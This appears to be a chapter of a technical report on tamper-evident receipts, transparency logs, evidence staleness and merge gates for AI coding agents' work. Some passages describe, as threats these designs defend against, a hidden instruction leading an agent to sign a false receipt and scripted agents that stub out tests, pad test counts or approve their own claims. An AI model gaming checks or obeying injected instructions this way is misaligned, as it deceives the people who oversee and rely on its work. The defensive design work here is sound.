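Figuera compares receipt systems by who holds the signing key. He distinguishes an agent's owner, whom it works for, from its operator, who runs it. If the shop rents a hosted coding agent from a vendor, the shop is the owner and the vendor is the operator.

| Who signs | Could the agent forge a receipt? | Could the operator? | Could the service that receives the call? |
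|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software that runs the agent | Only by taking control of that software | Yes | No |
| A proxy run by the operator | Only by breaking into the proxy | Yes | No |
| The service that receives the call | No | No | Yes |

An agent that holds its own key can sign anything, so a malicious instruction hidden in a file could make it sign a false receipt. The operator can also copy the key. The signature still ties the agent to its statement, and the Agent Passport System deliberately has agents sign their own action receipts.

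The software that runs the agent can keep the signing key away from the model, as Basu's NabaOS does. But whoever administers that software can read the key and rewrite past receipts.

A proxy, such as Farley's gateway, is a separate program, so a fault in the agent's software does not expose the key, but the proxy still belongs to the operator. Pipelock, a security product with this kind of proxy, lists independent third-party signing only as a future plan.

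If the code-hosting site signs a receipt for each merge request it receives, neither the agent nor the vendor can forge one, though the site could, alone or by agreement with the vendor. The site can also sign only for calls that reach it. The agent edits files and runs tests on the vendor's machines, where no outside party is present to sign receipts. The shop would still need a proxy's receipts for the edits and tests, and could ask for the site's signature on the merge.

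### Sello: receipts from the receiving service

Figuera's own protocol, Sello, has the service sign. The service also encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, which raises the problem of how a code-hosting site would know the owner's encryption key. If the agent simply supplied a key, a compromised agent could supply the wrong one. Sello puts the key inside the access token, the signed credential that the agent must present anyway. For a merge request, it works like this:

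1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the secret one. The token's issuer includes the public one in the agent's token and signs the token.
2. The agent sends the merge request with the token. The site checks the token's signature and takes the shop's key from it.
3. The site accepts or refuses the request.
4. It writes a short record with the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the outcome and the time, then encrypts the record with the shop's key.
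5. It signs the encrypted record together with a readable header, which contains a hash of the token, and sends the result to a public log named in the token.
6. Later, the shop hashes its copy of the token and searches the log for that hash. For each match, it checks that the log really contains the receipt, verifies the site's signature and decrypts the record.

Changing the key in the token would invalidate the token's signature. But this protection depends on the issuer. Figuera lists the keys that an attacker is assumed not to have, but doesn't include the issuer's signing key. If the vendor could issue tokens itself, it could give the agent a second token with a different key. The shop would never find the receipts linked to the second token, because it searches by the hash of the token it knows about.

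Encryption hides a receipt's contents but not its header, so anyone reading the log can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. They could also infer how busy the shop's agents are.

Creating and verifying receipts takes little computation. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the action's size. At the measured speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays, but a service can answer the agent first and send the receipt afterwards.

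Adoption is a much bigger obstacle. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and says services have no reason to take part, since no law, customer demand or commercial pressure pushes them to. He suggests this could change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that have them, or if customers paid more for services that issue them. The payment route seems the most plausible for a shop, because card processors already have to resolve disputes about who ordered what. Until then, the shop can get part of the benefit from the code-hosting site's audit log and the processor's statements. These records lack Sello's signatures, but the agent's vendor cannot edit them.

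### How a transparency log works

Sello needs a public log that its operator cannot change without being detected. A transparency log provides this with a Merkle tree, the structure also used in receipts with salted fields. The tree combines hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, covers every entry.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy version shows the steps. The log has four entries, and each entry's hash is a number below 101. Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101.

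```
                    root 25
                  /         \
               48             84
             /    \         /    \
           12      45     33      70
          edit    test   merge   another
                         request user's entry
```

To prove that the log contains the merge request, the log's operator supplies only two hashes, 70 and 48, as an inclusion proof. The auditor already has the receipt, so they can compute its hash, 33, and combine it with the other two to compute the root.

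- Combine 33 and 70. The sum 3 × 33 + 7 × 70 is 589, which leaves 84.
- Combine 48 and 84. The sum 3 × 48 + 7 × 84 is 732, which leaves 25, the root.

If someone had altered the merge request so that its hash was 34, the same steps would give 87 and then 46. With a real hash function, nobody could find an altered entry that leads back to the same root. Real logs also put one marker byte before an entry and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

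Anyone who kept an old root can also check that the log has only added entries. Suppose four more entries arrive, and their combined hash is 60. The new root is the remainder of 3 × 25 + 7 × 60, which is 91. Someone with the old root, 25, needs only the number 60 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

None of this stops the operator from keeping two trees. In the second, it could replace the merge request with an entry whose hash is 51, which gives a root of 100. It could then show the shop the root 25 and the auditor the root 100, and every proof would pass for both. This is called equivocation, and chains of receipts are also vulnerable to it. Farley warns that nothing in his format can detect it.

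The remedy is to use witnesses, outside parties who sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If there are $n$ witnesses and an auditor requires signatures from $k$ of them, two conflicting roots need $2k$ signatures between them, so at least $2k - n$ witnesses must have signed both. With three witnesses and two required signatures, the operator needs at least one dishonest witness to get conflicting roots accepted.

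The witnesses must be independent of the log and of each other, because three witness keys on one company's servers would add almost nothing. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype that uses different keys for the log and the witness, but the same people administer both. The paper acknowledges that each deployment has to establish independence.

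Witnesses also cannot ensure that a search returns every receipt. A log could return only ten of the shop's twenty receipts, each with a valid proof. Figuera suggests three remedies: a signed statement from the log that the results are complete, a search of a full copy of the log, or registration in several independent logs. Sello's first version includes none of them.

### What SCITT standardises

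The IETF has a working group on logs of this kind, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Its main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), became a proposed standard in June 2026. It generalises the logs that already record website certificates so that they can hold signed statements about any product.

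An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed inclusion proof. The policy must also be in the log, so an auditor can see which rules applied at the time.

Confusingly, SCITT calls the inclusion proof a "receipt". In the payment example, the gateway's action receipt would be the statement, and the SCITT receipt would be the log's proof that the statement was registered.

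A registered statement can still be false. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. The standard requires that everyone see the same log but lets each service choose how to ensure this, whether by special hardware, agreement among several machines or other evidence. A service can therefore follow the standard without outside witnesses, so the shop would need to ask whether it has them.

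The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page shows how far the rest of the work has come.

| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Published in June |
| Web interface for registering statements and fetching receipts | Approved, now with the editors |
| Proof format for logs built on Microsoft's CCF software | Due for review by the IETF's steering group on 17 December |
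| Proof format for Merkle Mountain Ranges, a variant of the Merkle tree | Became a group document in November |

The receipt format is a separate standard, published on 30 June. According to IETF (2026) slides for the group's July meeting, participants registered one signed statement with two independent services and verified both receipts. This is good evidence that the formats work together, although it was a demonstration rather than regular use.

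Records of AI agents' actions are not yet part of the standard. The page lists 39 related drafts, many of them about agents, but none is a group document. They include Toraman's profile and Mih's *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (2026), which Mih updated on 24 November. In Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log, a division that would suit the shop's gateway. At the July meeting, the chairs offered three options: finish the current work and wind down, take on a new charter, or keep a list of how other groups use SCITT. The IETF also declined Kühlewind's request for a session on auditing agents that month. The shop can rely on the log standards in the meantime.

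### When a named source counts as independent

A log preserves what the gateway signed, including anything the gateway attributes to someone else, such as the security scanner's "integrity: satisfied". Farley's full rule lets a verifier count such an entry as independent corroboration only if four conditions hold:

1. The entry carries the source's own signature.
2. The verifier has obtained the source's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the key's identifier matches the one in the entry.
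3. The verifier's own trust records show that the key is outside the control of whoever signed the receipt. At a minimum, the two keys must differ.
4. The signature is valid for exactly this claim under that key.

A dishonest gateway could try to vouch for itself in several ways.

| What the gateway does | Why the entry does not count |
|---|---|
| It names the scanner but adds no signature | Only the gateway has made the claim |
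| It copies the scanner's key identifier and invents a signature | The signature fails with the scanner's real key |
| It signs the claim with its own key and gives its own identifier | The source and the gateway are the same signer |
| It signs with a second key that the shop created under the name "scanner" | The keys differ, but the shop controls both |

The last two attempts could meet every condition except the one about control. A program can detect identical keys, but only someone who knows the organisations involved can tell that two different keys have the same owner. If an honest shop runs the scanner on its own server, even a genuine scan counts as the shop's own claim. The scan may be excellent evidence for the head of payments, but the outside auditor has to run another scan or find a scanner that the shop does not control.

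### Anchoring on a blockchain

Another way to put records beyond the shop's reach is to store their hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers maintain together. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, group an agent's recorded events into batches and build a Merkle tree over each. If $M_t$ is the root for batch $t$ and $H$ is the hash function, the system calculates

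$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

where $\|$ means joining the two values. Each $R_t$ depends on the one before, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. The system puts only $R_t$ and a link to its predecessor on the blockchain, and no event data.

The cost depends on how often it does this. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. The table gives the resulting cost of 100,000 events on Ethereum and on a cheaper "layer 2" network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

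| Events per batch | Time between anchors at one event a second | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

As with the gateway's hourly statements, records made since the last anchor remain exposed, so smaller batches are safer. The payment change produced only three receipts, which could stay unanchored for hours until a batch of 100 fills, so a shop should also anchor at fixed times.

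The full system adds about 27 microseconds per event to the about 20 that plain logging took. The figure of about 48 microseconds, described in the paper as added time, is the total recording time. Either figure is negligible compared with the time a test run takes.

In the tests, only the version with anchoring detected a forked history, and it did so at all ten positions tried. It compared the fork with roots stored elsewhere, which a witnessed log would also provide. The paper's comparison of anchoring methods treats trust in a transparency log as trust in its operator, which leaves out witnesses, and the paper includes no measurements of the alternatives.

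A blockchain's main advantage over a witnessed log is that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on a log and its witnesses. They still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, since a dishonest operator could keep a second history under another account. Someone must also have preserved the events themselves. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend simpler methods where they are enough, such as write-once storage for internal audits, or a log or timestamping service when the parties have already chosen an auditor. The shop fits one of these cases, so a blockchain would probably add little.

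### Stolen keys and backdated records

Suppose a thief copies the gateway's key on 1 November, and the shop notices on 10 November. On 5 November, the thief signs a false receipt for a test of simultaneous retries and dates it 3 August, before the merge. The signature is valid, and no one can tell from the receipt alone when it was really signed.

A log that records when each entry arrived would show that the receipt, dated August, arrived in November. Figuera therefore bases revocation on the log's time. A verifier rejects a receipt if it reached the log at or after its key's revocation date. Receipts logged before then stay valid, so one stolen key does not invalidate the shop's whole history.

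If the shop sets the revocation date to 10 November, when it noticed the theft, the false receipt passes this check. If it uses 1 November, the false receipt fails, but so do nine days of genuine ones. The earlier date is safer for payments, and the shop can repeat any tests whose receipts it loses. If it doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to use the last date on which it is confident the key was safe.

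Arrival times show only that a receipt existed by a certain moment. A genuine August receipt that the gateway first registered in November would look just like the thief's. The shop should therefore register receipts within minutes. Farley's appendix describes a working trial that does this with Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

An auditor checking receipts years later will also need to know when each key was valid. Alshammari and Bahsi recommend giving every new key a new identifier and keeping the old public keys with their periods of validity. Each revocation record should include who issued it, when it took effect and any period when someone unauthorized may have had the key. The auditor should compare this history with a separately approved copy, because someone who can rewrite the list of keys can make a forged receipt look genuine.

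### How long to keep everything

Figuera cites a six-month retention duty in the EU's AI Act for organisations that deploy high-risk systems. The shop's coding agent may well fall outside that category, and a better guide to retention is how late a payment dispute can arrive. The shop needs the receipts, the data behind their hashes, the history of keys, and the inclusion proofs with the witnesses' signed roots for that period, so that an auditor can check the records even if the log has closed.

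Deletion is harder, because a public log is designed never to remove an entry. The shop should register only hashes or encrypted records, so that it can later make the contents unreadable by destroying the key. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for its batch, so deleting only the event's key doesn't make the event unreadable. Anyone with the batch key can calculate the event's key again.

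The shop could also lose its secret Sello key by accident. Every past receipt would then become unreadable, and the first version of the protocol has no means of recovery. The shop should keep a spare copy offline, under the control of someone who does not run the agents.

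## How evidence expires when the code changes

On Monday, the test of 10,000 simultaneous retries passes, and the gateway logs a signed receipt for the result. On Tuesday, another agent edits the shop's shared database library, which the payment service uses to store identifiers. The library used to report an error when the database rejected a duplicate, but now it hides the error and continues as if it had stored the identifier. Two simultaneous attempts now both look like first attempts, so the service sends two charge requests, even though its own code hasn't changed.

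Monday's receipt is still genuine and shows that the test passed on Monday's code. It is stale evidence for a claim about Tuesday's code, meaning that it describes an earlier state and no longer supports the claim. The claim may still be true. If the agent had only reworded an error message in the library, retries would be as safe as before. But Monday's result cannot show whether the change affected retries, so someone has to run the test again.

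### Which code to tie a result to

A program can detect stale evidence by storing a hash of the code with each result and comparing that hash with a new one later, but it is difficult to choose which code to hash.

Hashing only the payment service would miss Tuesday's edit, because the service's own files did not change. Hashing the whole repository would catch the edit, but every result would expire whenever someone reworded a confirmation email. At thirty merges a day, few results would last an hour. Hashing the payment service together with everything it depends on avoids both problems.

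Common practice is closer to the first option. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses an approval if the pull request's diff (the changed lines the reviewer approved) later changes. Editing a library in a separate pull request normally doesn't change that diff, so the approval would remain.

### How Assay calculates staleness

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool of the same name that uses the third option. It works in four steps:

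1. It divides the repository into modules, usually one per directory, and computes a hash of each module from the names and hashes of its files.
2. It reads the import statements in the code to find out which modules use which.
3. It computes a combined hash for each module from the module's own hash and the combined hashes of the modules it uses directly. It starts with the modules that use no others.
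4. When an agent records a claim about a module, such as "tests pass", Assay stores the module's combined hash with it. The claim is fresh for as long as that hash stays the same.

This is a Merkle tree in which several branches can share a part. Suppose the shop's codebase has five modules, and hashes are again numbers below 101. If a module uses no others, its combined hash is its own hash. Otherwise, its combined hash is calculated with the toy rule from the transparency log, with the module's own hash on the left and the combined hash of the module it uses on the right.

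| Module | Uses | Own hash | Combined hash on Monday | Combined hash on Tuesday | Monday's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database library | Nothing | 20, then 21 | 20 | 21 | Stale |
| Payment service | Database library | 15 | 84 | 91 | Stale |
| Checkout | Payment service | 12 | 18 | 67 | Stale |
| Email templates | Nothing | 44 | 44 | 44 | Fresh |
| Email sender | Email templates | 9 | 32 | 32 | Fresh |

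For the payment service, Monday's calculation is 3 × 15 + 7 × 20 = 185, which leaves a remainder of 84 when divided by 101. Tuesday's is 3 × 15 + 7 × 21 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 91. The checkout doesn't use the database library directly, but its claims also expire because the change reaches it through the payment service.

Step 3 would fail if two modules used each other, since each combined hash would require the other one first. Assay therefore treats modules that depend on each other as one group with one combined hash. For a group $C$ and a hash function $H$,

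$$\hat{h}(C) = H(\text{own hashes of the modules in } C \;\|\; \text{combined hashes of the groups that } C \text{ uses directly})$$

An edit to any module in the group makes claims about all of them stale, which is correct because each depends on the others.

Tiwari and colleagues show that a claim about a module becomes stale exactly when that module or something it depends on changes. A change to a dependency changes its combined hash and the combined hash of every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If neither a module nor anything it depends on changes, its combined hash is calculated from the same inputs and stays the same. New dependencies are also detected, because adding an import changes the file that contains it.

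The proof assumes that Assay has found every dependency and that no two different inputs share a hash. It also concerns the code's text rather than its behaviour, so fixing a typo in a database library comment would make the same three modules' claims stale. The shop would waste some computer time on such edits, but that is less harmful than charging customers twice.

### What Assay's experiments measured

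Tiwari and colleagues compared the three options on five public repositories, assuming one claim per module. They picked modules at random, treated them as edited, and calculated which claims each option would recheck. The table gives averages over 100 trials with four edited modules. Hashing the whole repository always meant rechecking every claim.

| Repository | Modules | Rechecked with dependency hashes | Rechecked with module hashes | Needed rechecks that module hashes missed |
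|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The last column seems to average the trials' percentages, so trials with few needed rechecks count as much as trials with many. The other columns imply that, across all trials combined, module hashes missed about 93% of the rechecks Axum needed and about three quarters of those FastAPI needed.

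FastAPI's 7.9% is probably too low for everyday work. Most of its modules are documentation examples, so a random edit rarely affects anything else. But developers often edit the core package, which had 38 commits in 90 days, and an edit there makes claims about 177 of the 195 modules stale.

The experiment also treated Assay's own dependency graph as correct, so dependency hashes could not miss anything. In real use they can, because Assay finds imports by matching text patterns for every language except Python, and it can overlook code that a program loads or generates while running.

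None of the experiments used an AI model. Scripts made the edits and the claims, so anyone can reproduce the figures exactly, but the experiments do not show whether coding agents work better with Assay.

### The rule against a falling test count

Assay can also block a merge that lacks fresh, independently accepted evidence. In 12 scripted scenarios on a 12-file Python project, it allowed the three honest changes and blocked all nine that broke its rules. The violations included using test results from before the edit, forging an entry and letting an agent approve its own claim. The people who designed the check also wrote the scenarios, so an outsider might find tricks that it misses.

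One of the nine would have got past a check based only on whether the tests passed. The scripted agent broke the code and put a placeholder in place of the test that would have caught the fault. It then ran the tests, which passed, and a careless reviewer accepted the result. Assay blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than in earlier evidence about the same code. It does not allow that number to fall unless a person approves.

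The rule requires Assay to store only one number per claim, but an agent could get around it by adding an empty test for each test it deletes. Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording the identity of each test, which would expose this, although an agent could still keep a test's name and remove its contents. Neither trick would work on the payment contract's tests, as long as the agent cannot edit them.

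### Tracking smaller pieces of code

A directory is a coarse unit for deciding when evidence expires. If the payment service reads one value from a settings file that twenty services share, a change to any other value in that file would make the payment service's evidence stale.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) ties each claim to the particular functions and values that someone checked. The paper's test used seven generated projects with 96 behaviours each. Changes to some of the code and data these relied on affected about 17 behaviours per project, but tracking whole files flagged about 88. Without any tracking, a developer would have had no warning, since a project with one wrong value in a table still builds.

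Two models then had to work out which earlier claims still held. Haiku, the smaller model, did better with EA-Graph than with prose notes or no notes in all seven projects. Sonnet, the larger model, made no mistakes with EA-Graph but often made none without it either, so the benefit for stronger models is unclear.

*Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) gives selected functions separate hashes for their code, description, contract and evidence, so a tool can report which has changed. The prototype flagged all 50 relevant changes and ignored 17 unrelated edits in the same files. However, the code hash covers only the function's own text, so it would miss Tuesday's library edit, just as a module hash would. A function's behaviour can also change without its text changing if one of its calls reaches a different definition. *StateTape* (2026) detects this by comparing the graph of functions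 and calls before and after each edit.

### Dependencies outside the code

Even a perfect graph of the shop's code would leave out much of what the payment test depends on. Koch lists nine kinds of dependency that can be declared for a piece of evidence: source code, requirements, policy, environment, tools, models, datasets, hardware and authority.

| What changes | Evidence to recheck | Evidence that probably survives |
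|---|---|---|
| The shop upgrades its database | The test of simultaneous retries | The test that the app keeps its identifier |
| The build server gets a new compiler | Tests that ran on the old build | The approval of the requirements |
| The shop also wants to prevent duplicates when a customer places an order again | The contract, which excludes this case | Test results for the original guarantees |
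| The provider replaces the model that reviews code | Any measurement of how many faults the reviewer misses | The signed record of how the server built the release |

Hardware matters more for software inside devices. In one of Koch's examples, tests of a circuit board's pin connections become stale when the device gets a new board.

Koch also suggests that changing models may invalidate the old model's reviews. This seems too strict for unchanged code, because a fault the old model found is still there. However, the shop's estimate of its reviewer's reliability does not carry over to the new model.

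When a requirement changes, as in Goswami's Pong example, the team must show something different, even though no earlier result has become stale. A check that compares only code hashes would mark every result as fresh.

Assay also misses changes to packages from outside the repository, because its graph covers only imports between the shop's own files. Most projects list the exact version of each outside package in a lockfile, and Tiwari and colleagues propose tying some claims to that file's hash in future. Evidence from a security scan would need an expiry date as well as a hash, because the claim "no known vulnerabilities" can become false when a researcher publishes a flaw, even if nothing at the shop has changed.

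After a change, Koch classifies each dependency as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. A team may reuse evidence only if its dependencies are unchanged and the list of them is complete. If the list is incomplete, risky work needs more rechecking, because an unlisted dependency may have changed. The shop could start with a short list for the payment tests, covering the database version, its configuration, the compiler and the lockfile, and add to it whenever an incident reveals a missing dependency.

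Sometimes nobody at the shop can do the recheck. Suppose the card processor announces a change to how it handles repeated requests but has not yet published the details. Hsu and colleagues call a claim in this position "unprovable", so that an agent does not have to guess whether it is true. They also record the strength of evidence separately from its freshness. Thorough documentation of the processor's old behavior is strong evidence, but its strength should not make up for its being out of date. The payment service could keep running while the head of payments asks the processor for details, because an unprovable claim is not a reason to delete working code.

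### When an agent acts on stale evidence

Stale results can mislead agents as well as reviewers. An agent that repairs code in a loop reads a test report, edits the code and tests it again. If it receives an old report, it may try to fix a fault that is no longer there.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested how much harm this does. They used 27 short Python tasks, each with a faulty and a correct program. In one part of the experiment, they gave a model the correct program and a test report and asked for a revision, but allowed it to return the program unchanged. Some reports were current, while others came from the faulty program but were presented as describing the current one. In a third condition, neutral text of the same length replaced the report. They ran each combination five times per task, for 135 runs per combination.

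| What the model received with correct code | Runs in which the 7-billion-parameter model broke it | Runs in which the 14-billion-parameter model broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Current report | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Stale report | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |
| Neutral text | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |

In one task, the program had to shift each letter of a text by four places, but the faulty version shifted them by twelve. When the smaller model received the old report with the corrected program, it changed the shift back to twelve in all five runs. The report's inputs and expected outputs were right, and its only error was the statement that they described the current program.

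For the larger model, the difference between stale and current reports is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.034 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the difference between stale reports and neutral text could be due to chance. The larger model tended to edit correct code whenever it received long, unhelpful input, so the stale content may explain only part of the harm. For the smaller model, no comparison was statistically significant.

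A simple formula shows when another revision is a bad bet. Let $q$ be the probability that the current code is correct, $\alpha$ the probability that a revision repairs faulty code, and $\beta$ the probability that it breaks correct code. The expected change in the probability of correct code is

$$(1-q)\,\alpha - q\,\beta$$

which is negative when $q > \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With current reports, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 faulty programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so revising stops being worthwhile once the code is about 97% likely to be correct. If stale reports led to as many repairs, which the experiment did not test, the limit would fall to 78%.

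Gao and colleagues propose storing every test report with a hash of the code and a hash of the test suite. The software that runs the agent would pass on a report only if its code hash matched the current code, and would otherwise run the tests again. This rule would have blocked every harmful stale report in the recorded runs, but that result was inevitable because each of those reports came from a different program and so had a different code hash.

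Results were less clear in a live trial that combined the rule with a check on each proposed change and a saved copy of the last good version. Harm to correct programs fell from 13 of 135 runs to none, though this difference could be due to chance. Successful repairs of faulty programs also fell, from 100 to 93. Tests on 24 bugs from real projects found no significant benefit, mainly because the agents finished so few tasks. The two models in the main experiment were small and are now old, and current models may be better at recognising that a report does not match the code.

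Old code can mislead an agent in the same way as an old report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes models that received outdated snippets and wrote calls that didn't fit the current code. Adding current snippets reduced such errors by 47 to 65 percentage points, even when the outdated ones remained. That test had only 17 examples, but matching hashes takes so little effort that the shop has little reason to wait for better data.

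### Carrying expiry up to the argument

Learning that a test result is stale helps the head of payments only if she can see which claims depend on it. A traditional assurance case does not show this, because its authors finish it before the system enters service and expect to change it rarely. A dynamic assurance case connects the argument to current data, so when the evidence changes, the status of the claims it supports changes too.

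*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes an aviation safety tool that uses colours to show confidence in evidence and claims. Each piece of evidence has a condition, for example that a sensor's signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Green means high confidence, orange means uncertainty and red means little or no confidence. A claim is green only if everything below it is green. Under the paper's strict rule, one red item makes the claim above it red.

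The same rules work for Tuesday's edit, if stale evidence counts as orange.

| Part of the payment argument | Monday | After the library edit | After the test runs again and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every retry carries the same identifier | Green | Green | Green |
| Test of simultaneous attempts | Green | Orange | Red |
| The service sends at most one charge request per identifier | Green | Orange | Red |
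| Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction | Green | Orange | Red |

Denney and colleagues also describe a permissive rule, under which a claim turns red only if nothing below it is green. That rule would be wrong here because the payment argument depends on all its parts.

An edit near the bottom of a large case could turn most of it orange. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that limits the rechecking for a self-parking car. When a requirement changes, the system always reruns the steps that use the requirement directly, such as translating it into a formal specification. It reruns later steps, such as checking the car's path planner, only if the specification comes out different. Similarly, if someone edited a comment in the shop's database library and the rebuilt file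 was identical, the payment tests would not need to run again. The paper reports only preliminary experience and does not measure how much work this saves.

Some evidence takes people days to replace, so a team also needs to decide what to renew first. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose estimating in advance the effort needed to replace each item. After a change, the team would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new proofs, simulations or manual reviews for the invalid and uncertain claims based on effort and danger. So far they have built only the part that regenerates the argument when certain formal specifications or their results change, and demonstrated it on a robot that inspects nuclear stores.

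A claim can also lose support because of what happens in use. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach measurements from a running system to individual claims. They calculate belief in a claim from $r$ observations that support it and $s$ that contradict it:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$, usually 2, keeps belief low when there are few observations. After 998 payments without a duplicate, belief would be 998/1,000, or 99.8%. One duplicate would reduce it only to 998/1,001, or 99.7%. Because simple counting reacts so weakly, Herd and colleagues add an immediate penalty for each violation. They also allow for reducing the weight of old measurements until new ones arrive.

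Their method suits claims about rates, such as how often a car's camera detects a traffic cone, which they tested. The payment claim contains the word "never", so one confirmed duplicate disproves it. The shop should then turn the claim red and look for the cause, however many payments have gone through correctly.

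## Merging or releasing only on sufficient evidence

If the shop merges Tuesday's library edit and only then reruns the payment test, some customers may pay twice before anyone sees the claim turn red. A gate is a check that reverses this order by blocking a step, such as a merge or release, until stated conditions hold. Many teams already use a simple gate on their code-hosting site, which can refuse to merge a pull request that lacks an approval or a passing test run. A stricter gate also checks whether the evidence covers the contract, applies to this version and comes from sources entitled to give it.

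### How a gate reaches a decision

In Koch's design, the procedure for a merge goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the exact commit, the frozen contract, the shop's policy, the level of risk, the evidence, and any approvals or exceptions. The contract, policy and risk level come from a place the agent cannot edit.
2. Check that current evidence about this commit supports every required claim, under the sufficiency rule described for evidence contracts.
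3. Check that whoever produced the evidence was independent enough, that the approvals are valid, and that someone has dealt with each known risk.
4. Record the decision and the reasons for it.
5. Repeat the most important checks immediately before the merge takes effect.

Koch calls the record in step 4 a gate receipt. Suppose an agent asks to merge the library edit after rerunning the quick payment tests, but not the slower ones for simultaneous retries and restarts. The receipt might read:

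```
TASK AND GATE    Database library edit, merge to shared code
SUBJECT          Commit 8c1f...
REQUIREMENTS     Payment contract, version 2
POLICY           sha256:77ab...
RISK             High, because payments depend on this library
REQUIRED         Guarantees 1 to 4
ADMITTED         Guarantees 1 and 4
STALE            Guarantees 2 and 3 (tests older than the edit)
TO DO            Rerun the tests for Guarantees 2 and 3
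INDEPENDENCE     I2 required, I2 achieved
APPROVALS        Head of payments, for this commit
EXCEPTIONS       None
DECISION         Denied, because required evidence is stale
```

An action receipt for the same request might record only that the gateway let the agent ask for a merge. The gate receipt also records which claims had support at that moment and which did not. Keeping receipts for refusals as well as approvals lets the agent see what is missing and lets an auditor check later whether anyone kept retrying until a merge request passed.

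### From permission to an acceptable result

Like an "allow" receipt, a gate's decision records only permission. Koch separates four states that a single "done" would blur.

| State | In the payment example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | The gate allows the release | The release program crashes before it starts |
| Executed | The release program has run | The old version is still serving customers |
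| Outcome observed | Someone has compared charges with orders on the new version | The comparison shows duplicates |
| Outcome acceptable | The comparison shows one charge per order | A rarer fault appears later |

The deployment server at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, once accepted a request before the running software had changed. The company now requires evidence from the running service, including its identity and health, before it counts a deployment as complete, as Pang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Loop Engineering* (2026).

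Permission can also end between the decision and the merge. Suppose the gate allows the payment change at 10:00. At 10:02 the support staff report a new duplicate charge, and the head of payments withdraws her approval. At 10:03 the merge program goes ahead, relying on the approval it read at 10:00. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that a complete and current justification must exist when the effect becomes permanent. Losing one approval does not matter if another valid one covers the same action, so a deputy's approval could still permit the merge if the shop's rules allow it.

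Koch's final recheck covers the commit, the policy, the approver's authority, the scope of the action, and whether anyone has already used the approval. It has to be atomic, meaning nothing can change between the recheck and the merge. On GitHub, this is easy to do for the commit. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a merge script at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup, that guards against a late push by sending the checked commit's hash with the request to merge. This guard covers only the commit, so detecting a withdrawn approval requires a separate check.

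### A waiver is not a pass

Sometimes a team has good reason to go ahead without all the evidence. Koch distinguishes several decisions that people often lump together as "approved anyway".

| Decision | What it does | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time | The team may release this commit without the backup-database test, for one week |
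| Concession | Accepts a known fault in a specific case | One discontinued version of the app may still cause duplicates |
| Dispensation | Changes when an obligation is due, but not what it requires | The processor's documentation may arrive two weeks after release |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | Accepts the possible consequences, without treating a failed check as passed | The shop will refund duplicates that the processor causes |
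| Deferral | Leaves the question open and permits nothing | Nobody has decided what to do if a retry asks for a different amount |

If an exception covers a missing item, the gate outputs "waived", not "pass", so that someone investigating duplicate charges months later can see that the backup-database test never ran. Recording waivers separately also lets the shop count them and find any test that it waives every week, which is either unnecessary or broken.

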